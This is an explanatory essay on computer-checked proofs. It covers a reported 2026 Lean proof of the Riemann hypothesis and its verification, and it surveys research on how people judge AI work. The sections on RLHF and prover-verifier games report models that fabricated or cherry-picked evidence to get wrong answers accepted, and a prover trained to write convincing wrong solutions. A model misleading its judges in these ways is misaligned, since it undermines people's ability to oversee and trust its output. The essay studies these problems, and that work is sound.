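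The Pythagorean triples problem has an even larger proof. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether you can colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825.

Anyone can check the first half by testing every triple in the colouring that Heule and his colleagues found for the first 7,824 numbers. The second half is much harder. The number 7,825 forms one triple with 625 and 7,800 and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If the first pair is red and the second is blue, no colour is left for 7,825. Recolouring some of the earlier numbers could fix this, so the proof has to show that every colouring fails somewhere. The team used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce the problem to just under a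 trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in about two days. The proof takes up 200 terabytes.

Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed it with a checking program that had itself been formally proved correct. Every step is simple, and people fully understand the method that produced them. But the proof gives no reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than, say, 6,000, and nobody has derived one from it.

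### Tymoczko's objection and a reply

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought they expected a proof to be convincing and formalizable, and also surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. The four-colour proof convinced people, but nobody could survey it. Its key step relied on observing a computer's output, which is the kind of evidence a physicist gets from an experiment.

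Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon who proves many results that other mathematicians can check, and they come to trust him. He then gives results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have better reasons to trust computers.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether we have a proof, and isn't part of what makes something a proof. A computer lets people check longer proofs, just as pencil and paper do. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary proofs also depend on someone calculating correctly, so Tymoczko's empirical element was there before computers.

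Teller's reply is convincing about verification, and formal proofs have made it stronger, because people can repeat a kernel's check but not Simon's private reasoning. The reply does less to restore comprehension. A mathematician who surveyed a proof usually learned why it worked while checking it, but a computer check only verifies that the proof is correct.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

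The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,627. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting the primes up to any large x is never much more than √x times log x.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex values of s. His hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, except those at negative even numbers, lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is ½. The generalized hypothesis extends this to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

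Experts did not expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October, five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make headway on the problem, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

### Alpöge's announcement

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved both hypotheses in less than six weeks. With the note he released 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines.

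There was no written proof. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that the document he could have generated would have been unreadable. He had contributed ideas from a simpler version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where they might apply. Near the end, Claude moved well ahead of him. He said he would try to understand and explain the argument, and he expected others to simplify it a great deal.

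In the three older proofs, people designed the argument and gave a computer the cases too numerous to do by hand. Alpöge started with a complete formal proof and still had to work out much of the argument.

### A day of checking

The note was online by 14:20 UTC, and other mathematicians began checking the files at once. Andrew Sutherland at MIT recorded his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as they came in.

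| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 modules compile without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepts every module in a second pass |
| 19:05 | Nanoda accepts the exported proof, after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts it, after just over three minutes |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean, another checker, accepts every module |

A few checks needed a second attempt. Five modules reached lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed when Sutherland raised it. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in the files, but a newer version did. Lean's official comparison of the proof with the intended statement was still running shortly after 22:00.

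Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported the next day, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that his own compilation and kernel checks had finished without errors. He also scanned the files for unproved assumptions and explained why the formal statements match the hypotheses.

The communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, less than 24 hours after the note appeared. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several kernels accepted it.

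The statement was ready long before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit theirs. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added it to Mathlib, along with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15. Dirichlet's theorem was already known, and a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have caused trouble when people used them to prove it.

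Claude was also involved in the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had also written con-leche. Someone worried that Claude might have deceived people about its own proof has reason to give less weight to those results on their own. But Lean's kernel and nanoda existed independently of Claude, many other people compiled the files, and Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for repeating the checks. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can do so without Claude.

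### A readable manuscript with an error

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Maria Masullo's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that Masullo had worked on the 940-page manuscript for 12 years. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it for months and given extensive feedback.

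Experts can discuss the manuscript's strategy, which starts from a known formula that equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes developed a version that worked for finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo tried to extend it to all primes. But according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), someone using AI found an error within eight hours. Masullo and Conrad already knew about some gaps and had planned to spend another year on them.

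An error in a readable proof can sometimes be repaired. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way around it in 1994. They could do this because they understood what the faulty step was for. On 20 November, mathematicians had a verified proof they couldn't explain, as well as a proof they couldn't verify even though they could explain its ideas.

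### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Rubinstein reports that it passed all his checks the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

The new version rewrites Alpöge and Claude's proof, so most of the original length can't have come from the depth of the argument. This compact version is still hard to read. Sernau's team also made a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. People usually need names, intermediate statements and some repetition to follow a proof, while a kernel can check it without them.

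### How the argument works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the original proof, divides it into 14 components and links them to the Lean files. The last part of the argument is the easiest to follow. It uses a quantity that measures how the primes up to y depart from their expected pattern:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

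The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The logarithms are natural, and γ is a constant, about 0.577.

For y = 10, the sum is 9.114, and adding the other two terms gives G(10) = 1.861. Those two terms cancel the expected growth, leaving a constant, log 2π (about 1.838), plus one wave for each zero of the zeta function and a tiny correction. If a zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like y^β. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is always ½, which would keep G(10) within about 0.15 of the constant. The actual difference is 0.023.

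A zero with β above ½ would produce a wave that eventually outgrew √y. Because a wave rises as well as falls, an upper bound on G alone is enough to rule out such a zero. The proof establishes an upper bound only slightly higher than √y for suitable combinations of sums like this one, over ranges that start arbitrarily far out. So no zero can lie to the right of the critical line, and none can lie to the left, because it would have a mirror image on the right.

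The hard part is proving the ceiling. The proof extends a method Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the 1850s, which compares the size of a number with the primes that divide it. For example, 20!/(10! × 10!) is 184,756. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides 20! but not 10!, so each divides 184,756. Their product, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189, therefore can't be larger than 184,756. In general, this method limits how many primes can lie between n and 2n.

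Alpöge and Claude's proof makes a similar comparison for large families of highly symmetric functions. It builds them using long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one such function into another. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to count the points on certain curves. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes m times over at each point. A polynomial of degree d can do this at no more than d/m points, so a large m puts a strong limit on the number of points.

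The new proof uses the chain of lifts in place of vanishing m times over, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Each extra lift forces more divisibility, but the loss from controlling the errors grows with the square of the number of lifts. The best balance comes at about √x lifts, where x measures how far the sum over primes extends. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length, which he singles out in his note as astonishing.

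This outline leaves out nearly all the difficulty. The proof controls the errors using deep results from several areas of modern number theory, which few people know well and perhaps nobody knows in full.

### How far the explanations reach

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both written with Claude and two other AI systems. He covers only the zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, labelled (M), and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces (M) to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

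The atlas makes nearly the same division. Kernels checked the later steps on their own, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption.

| Part of the argument | What kernels have checked | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| From no zeros on the right to the full hypothesis | The step alone and the whole proof | A complete argument, using standard facts |
| From the ceiling to no zeros on the right | The step alone and the whole proof | A complete argument |
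| The ceiling | The whole proof and some pieces separately | A plan that depends on 13 unproved hypotheses |

The 13 hypotheses are gaps in the explanation and don't make the theorem less certain, because the Lean proof assumes none of them. Someone studying the proof can take one hypothesis at a time and look for the part of the Lean code that establishes it. An AI-written guide may describe a slightly different argument from the formal one, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Rubinstein reduces this risk by stating which inputs he takes from the Lean files. He also works through the simplest case in full, so readers can test their understanding on a concrete example.

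By 28 November he had also released an outline of the shortened proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main mathematics lecture theatre at Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, give a talk. Many mathematicians clearly wanted to know more than that the kernels had accepted the proof.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's most famous move. Both were surprising, but they differed in how quickly people could understand and check them. Fan Hui saw the point of move 37 in about ten seconds, though nobody could prove that it was the best move. Mathematicians could be sure of the Riemann proof within a day, but they were still working out its central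 estimate a week later.

Zador prefers a comparison with Deep Blue, which won by searching more deeply than any person could. He notes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. This is consistent with Claude having tried a huge number of combinations of known tools. But a finished proof contains little evidence of the search that produced it, and by Alpöge's account the work began with a new idea in a simpler setting. Zador says he isn't a mathematician, and his map of the fields the proof draws on comes from automatic analysis of text and code.

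### Digestion

Tao calls the work of explaining a new proof and absorbing it into its field digestion. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far this work had got, with the most digested first:

- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof, with a Lean version, that a frictionless fluid can develop infinite values in finite time with no outside force.
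- Alpöge and Buckmaster had a similar result for fluids with friction. Their paper was technically readable and its strategy was clear, but it still needed proper writing.
- The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

The ranking separates several stages that used to overlap when one person did most of the work. It doesn't measure certainty, since all three had Lean proofs. Somebody generates a proof, and others verify it. They then extract its strategy and write a version that professionals can read, until eventually people in the field can use the ideas without going back to the original. Generating the Riemann proof took under six weeks, and verifying it took a day. By early December, people had extracted much of the strategy and were working on a readable version. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but pointed out that mathematicians at least had a human author to talk to.

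The order of these stages can vary. Fortnow's colleagues had simpler proofs of the fast 3-SAT algorithm within about two days. In the same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The weaker statement says that all the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. One mathematician called the implications "staggering". So a proof in this field isn't impossible to understand just because an AI wrote it. But even long effort may not produce a proof that people can check by hand, since decades of work on the four-colour theorem made its proof shorter and more certain without removing the need for a computer.

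### Does an unexplained proof advance mathematics?

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They saw solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

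Until recently, anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have had to develop ideas that other people could learn, so a proof would have been a good proxy for new understanding. A company that aims directly at the theorem can now get the proof first and leave the understanding for later, or for somebody else.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take a stronger position in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Part of its value is that you can believe a theorem without relying on somebody's word, because in principle you can check the whole proof yourself. Ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians catch over time because many of them can read and discuss the argument.

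This describes well what mathematicians want from proofs, but it works poorly as a definition of a proof. The computer's part of the four-colour theorem would still not count after 50 years, and Alpöge's Lean files would become a proof once somebody explained them well enough, even though the files themselves hadn't changed. It is clearer to say that in both cases there is a proof, but it lacks an explanation.

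The theorem is useful in the meantime. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and for Dirichlet L-functions they can now drop the "if". In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number n is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, the test needs only the whole numbers up to 2(log n)², or about 106,000 for a number with 100 digits. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without understanding the proof. The gain is modest, because a slower test that needs no unproved assumption has existed since 2002.

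Understanding matters more when people want to go beyond the theorem. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that a conjecture by Emil Artin, about how often the powers of a given number leave every possible non-zero remainder when divided by a prime, follows from the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than the certified proof covers. Alpöge expects the method to work for more functions, but to extend it themselves, mathematicians need to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions. Until then, their best option may be to ask Claude for another proof.

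## People judging AI work that no program can check

A kernel could check the Riemann proof because Claude wrote it in Lean. Most work people ask AI to do has no such checker. No program can establish that an essay treats its sources fairly or that a plan will succeed. Tests can expose faults in ordinary code, but only on the inputs somebody thought to try. Mathematicians still write most proofs in words, which a kernel cannot check. In these cases a person has to read the work and decide whether it is right, usually in far less time than they would need to do it.

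### Wrong answers that people accept

Companies train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method rewards an answer for seeming right to the people who judge it, even if it is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. Models answered questions about a long passage or wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training didn't make the models better at either task, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

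After training, the models defended wrong answers about a passage by inventing evidence or choosing it selectively. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that the judges came up with. The models were small, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Other researchers later reported bugs in the training code and didn't find the effect in the one experiment they corrected.

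Studies with other designs also suggest that people are poor at catching mistakes that are fluently expressed. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which good explanations made wrong conclusions harder to reject, and people became more confident after accepting bad advice. Programmers and scientists missed errors in code that AI had written for them.

Good writing can also hide the parts of a proof that most need checking. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that human authors usually leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers learn to slow down at these signs. An AI-written proof may present the hard steps and the routine ones as equally easy.

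### Training a strong model to convince a weaker one

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them.

The prover played two roles, and in both it was rewarded when the verifier accepted its solution. The solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so it gradually became harder to fool. Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover might have learned to convince a verifier that was easy to fool.

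The researchers then asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its most heavily optimised solutions as checking less optimised ones.

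The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for right answers. The method also needs an answer key during training to identify wrong solutions, which is available for school mathematics but not for work such as a business plan.

### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

A person who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check a single objection to it. Deciding whether a 50-page proof is valid could take weeks, but if someone claims that a lemma on page 30 fails for n = 4, the reader can try n = 4. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a method for comparing AI models, drawing on theoretical work about debates between AIs.

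In their method, the models write the questions as well as the answers. Each question goes through two stages:

- The model that wrote the question also has to answer it. All the other models look for faults in the question and in that answer, and one confirmed fault is enough to discard the question.
- Another model then answers the question. The author can accept this answer or object to it, and an objection has to identify a specific problem that someone can check.

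The two models can argue about an objection for up to five turns each. The models not involved then judge it. If they all agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a person decides. The result depends on the kind of objection.

| Objection that the judges uphold | Result |
|---|---|
| The answer contains an error | The answering model loses |
| The answer leaves out something needed to check it | The answering model loses |
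| The question is ambiguous or contradictory | The question is dropped |

Under the second rule, a correct answer can lose if it is too obscure. Like Kirchner's verifier, this rule rewards models for writing answers that people can check.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields, and the other seven answered it, for a total of 352 questions and 2,464 answers. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science settled disputes, using any tool they wanted, including AI. The work took them about 90 hours in total.

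To turn wins and losses into a ranking, Marro and colleagues estimated a strength for each answering model and a difficulty for each question:

probability that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − difficulty))

An answer has a 50% chance of surviving if strength and difficulty are equal, and a 73% chance if strength is one unit higher. A question's difficulty combines how hard its author's questions generally are with an adjustment for that question, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

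The ranking looks sensible. DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro formed the top group, and GPT-3.5, by far the oldest model, came last. Scores calculated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking also broadly matched the models' results in three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

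Marro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with each of the models in turn. The ranking hardly changed, even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. They see this as a sign that people could judge models much stronger than themselves. The result is encouraging, but nobody had trained the competing models to win arguments in front of a weak judge. After such training, GPT-3.5 might do much worse, just as people did worse against the sneaky prover.

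### What survives is not always right

If a judge correctly upholds an objection, the answer has that fault, but an answer that draws no valid objection may still have faults its critics missed. Marro and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that no critic has shown to be wrong within a fixed budget, and they accept that stronger critics may later show it to be wrong.

They also estimated how often wrong answers went undetected. They took pairs of answers to the same question, neither of which anyone had shown to be wrong, and used GPT-5.4 to check whether the two contradicted each other. The answers conflicted in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5, but no more than 0.4% for pairs of leading models.

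The low rate for the leading models is only partly reassuring. Two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so this test can't detect it. Human judges may not detect it either, because they see only the disputes on which the AI judges disagree.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems they have solved but not published. Experts formally refereed the results of the second batch in spring 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without help.

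Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They placed it in one of four categories, and the project's editors then gave a final verdict. A mistake called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
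|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Solutions in the first two categories counted as passes. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one pass. Technical faults lowered the totals. ProofCouncil produced no solution for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and timeouts corrupted parts of Momus's run.

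Checking the solutions probably cost more than generating them. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days, and if all of them worked throughout, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. The editors then needed several more days. Each referee received modest research funding, but Abouzaid and colleagues give no total for the refereeing. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost about $12 each to produce, much less than a day and a half of a specialist's time.

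The referees' reports show what made the proofs hard to judge. Many solutions explained routine steps in great detail but covered the difficult step only briefly. One solution attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove, and all three referees noticed that the paper didn't contain it.

A solution to a problem about random processes had a subtler error. It cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions. The whole argument depended on this difference. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

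Even specialists couldn't always settle a question in two days. One solution relied on a "fact" cited as being in the literature. The referees established that it wasn't, spent a lot of time trying to prove it, and concluded that it was probably true but that a proof would need substantial work. The editors rejected the solution.

Some correct proofs were badly explained. One included a summary of its strategy that a referee called "at best misleading", although the technical details were right. Another followed much the same plan as the human proof, but a referee described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The referees could verify these proofs, but readers would learn less from them than from a good human proof. But ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes by a new route that impressed all three referees, so they did learn something from that proof.

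The referees for First Proof had an easier task than they would with an open problem, because someone had already found a fairly short proof and everyone knew the problem was solvable. Tao notes that a website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. In many cases no expert has volunteered to check them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to.

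### Penalties for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong solutions in its third batch, in October 2026, because referees lose time on bad proofs. A system would score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong solution. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

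Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 needed to pass. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, none. Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. The paper warns against combining these results with the second batch's, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

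*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege used the option to submit nothing on five problems and scored zero on each. Three of the five solutions it did submit were correct. Humanize solved no problems, and all its submissions contained major errors. A referee with little time would much rather receive Siege's work, even though Siege solved fewer than half the problems.

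The solutions were more often correct than clearly written. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven for ProofCouncil, which builds on the same model.

### AI readers of a human proof

In November 2026, people used AI to look for mistakes in a human's work, Masullo's proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Torres quotes Vakil's update to his announcement: "several people have contacted me to report problems in the proposed proof". These people had used different AI models. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof.

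Many of the gaps were obvious. APPSO reports that on page 514, a section meant to combine the results for separate primes consists of a heading and a footnote that reads "Include section." The chapter that should derive the hypothesis is two pages long, and one of its theorems stops after introducing a number field. A later chapter relies on a theorem that the draft never states. The manuscript also has 17 question-mark placeholders for references.

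Other problems required more understanding. According to one theorem, all but finitely many primes contribute nothing to a certain total, but the theorem includes a variable with no stated range of values. Someone who went through the draft with AI tools wrote on the forum LessWrong that the first six chapters were mostly complete and that the formula for individual primes looked like a real contribution, but that the step to all primes, which is almost equivalent to the hypothesis itself, was missing.

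Finding the main gaps in 940 pages within hours is very useful. It is weaker evidence that AI can find subtle errors, because anyone who turned to page 514 would have seen the missing section. The AI models mainly saved people time finding the right pages. Once a reader had the page number, she could confirm the gap without trusting the AI.

### When the critic finds nothing

A reader is in a weaker position when an AI critic raises no objections, because she has no flagged step to check and has to rely on how often the critic catches mistakes.

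Suppose 40 out of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic catches 80% of the wrong ones without raising false alarms. It flags 32 answers. Of the 68 that remain, eight are wrong, or about 12%. Then suppose the model writing the answers has learned to avoid the kinds of mistake this critic detects, so the critic catches only 20%. It flags eight answers, and 32 of the remaining 92 are wrong, or about 35%. The reader sees "no errors found" for the unflagged answers in both cases, but those answers are about three times as likely to be wrong in the second.

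As with proof checkers, a second critic helps most if its blind spots differ from the first one's. If it also catches 80% of wrong answers, and its misses are unrelated to the first critic's, it reduces the eight remaining errors to one or two. Critics from different companies may still share blind spots if they learned from similar text.

What the critic examined also matters. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, a second language model graded a system's solutions to the third batch by comparing only the final statements with the published answers. It did not review the proofs, so a system could get a good grade for a correct conclusion with a bad argument.

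People can measure a critic's catch rate by giving it work that experts have already judged. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes such a test, based on the referees' reports from First Proof's second batch. Of its 16 proofs, 13 are flawed, so a critic that rejected everything would be right 81% of the time. A critic's overall score therefore means little unless readers also know how many of the three correct proofs it accepted. With so few correct proofs, any estimate of how often it accepts them would be very uncertain.

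Tao expects AI critics to be useful for filtering out obviously inadequate work before it reaches referees. But he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees, because passing a filter doesn't replace acceptance by other mathematicians.

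## When checking a solution is easier than finding it

Anyone can check the factors of 8051 with one multiplication, but the referees of First Proof's second batch needed about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Complexity theory explains part of this difference. It compares problems by how quickly the work of solving or checking them grows with the size of the input. The theory covers only exactly stated problems, so people still disagree about how far it applies to research, products and plans.

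### Proving yes, no and "nothing better"

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions. They treat an amount of work as manageable if it is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³.

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.
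- coNP contains the questions where every "no" has such a certificate.

One example is seating guests so that no two enemies share a table. With two tables, the question is in all three classes. A program can quickly find either a seating plan or a loop of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next, which proves that no plan exists.

With three tables, a seating plan still proves a "yes", so the question is in NP. But nobody knows a certificate for "no" that is always short. Four guests who are all enemies of each other would prove a "no", but a seating can be impossible without such a group. For example, five guests in a loop, each an enemy of the next, need three tables, so a sixth guest who is everyone's enemy has nowhere to sit. In larger parties, every small group may fit at three tables even though the whole party doesn't.

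The three-table question is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists and that P and NP therefore differ. Nobody has proved this, and the fast 3-SAT algorithm of 2026 did not settle the question. Most also believe that NP and coNP differ.

Proving that a solution is the best possible requires showing both that it works and that nothing better exists. Suppose a courier finds a 412 km route through 30 towns. The route proves that 412 km is possible. To prove that it is the shortest, the courier also has to show that no shorter route exists, and no known method always gives a short proof of that. Ruling out any sorting program shorter than AlphaDev's took a long search for the same reason.

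Some "no" answers do have short certificates. For example, 8051 has no factor between 2 and 50, and the factorization 83 × 97 proves this once you have checked that both numbers are prime. The same method works for numbers with hundreds of digits, although nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find their factors. So a question can seem hard to answer even though either answer, yes or no, would be easy to check.

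### Why a winning chess move is hard to prove

A seating plan is a single object, but a proof that a chess move wins must answer every possible reply. In a mate in 12, Black replies up to 11 times. If Black has two choices each time, the proof covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines of play. With ten choices each time, it covers 100 billion. Different lines often reach the same position, which shortens the proof, but nobody knows how to shorten it enough in every case.

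To study how the work grows, theorists imagine chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board gets larger. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins this game is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Because P and EXPTIME provably differ, no polynomial-time program can play this game perfectly.

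If every win in this game had a short certificate, then every "yes" answer in EXPTIME would have one too, and EXPTIME would equal NP. Almost no theorist expects this, but nobody has proved it false.

The theorem is about boards of increasing size, so it doesn't show that any particular move on an ordinary board lacks a short proof. Many moves have one, such as the first move of a mate in two. A tablebase proves its results for ordinary chess, but the proof isn't short, because the checker has to go through the whole table.

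### Questioning someone you don't trust

A checker can confirm more by asking questions whose answers the other side can't prepare. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls, which look identical to you, have different colours. You hold the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you swapped them. Your friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

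Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It can convince you of a difference that you can't see, but it leaves no certificate to show anyone else. Someone who only reads your record of the answers can't be sure that you kept the coin tosses secret.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes NP, coNP and perfect play in games with a limited number of turns. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a related result, the PCP theorem. If a solution to an NP problem is encoded in the right way, a checker can learn something about whether it is correct by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

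But these theorems don't hold when a computation depends on a "black box" such as human judgement. Shamir's method turns the problem into equations between polynomials and tests them at random values. The test usually exposes a false equation, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values. The method can't check a computation that depends on a lawyer's opinion of a contract clause, because nobody can write that opinion as a polynomial.

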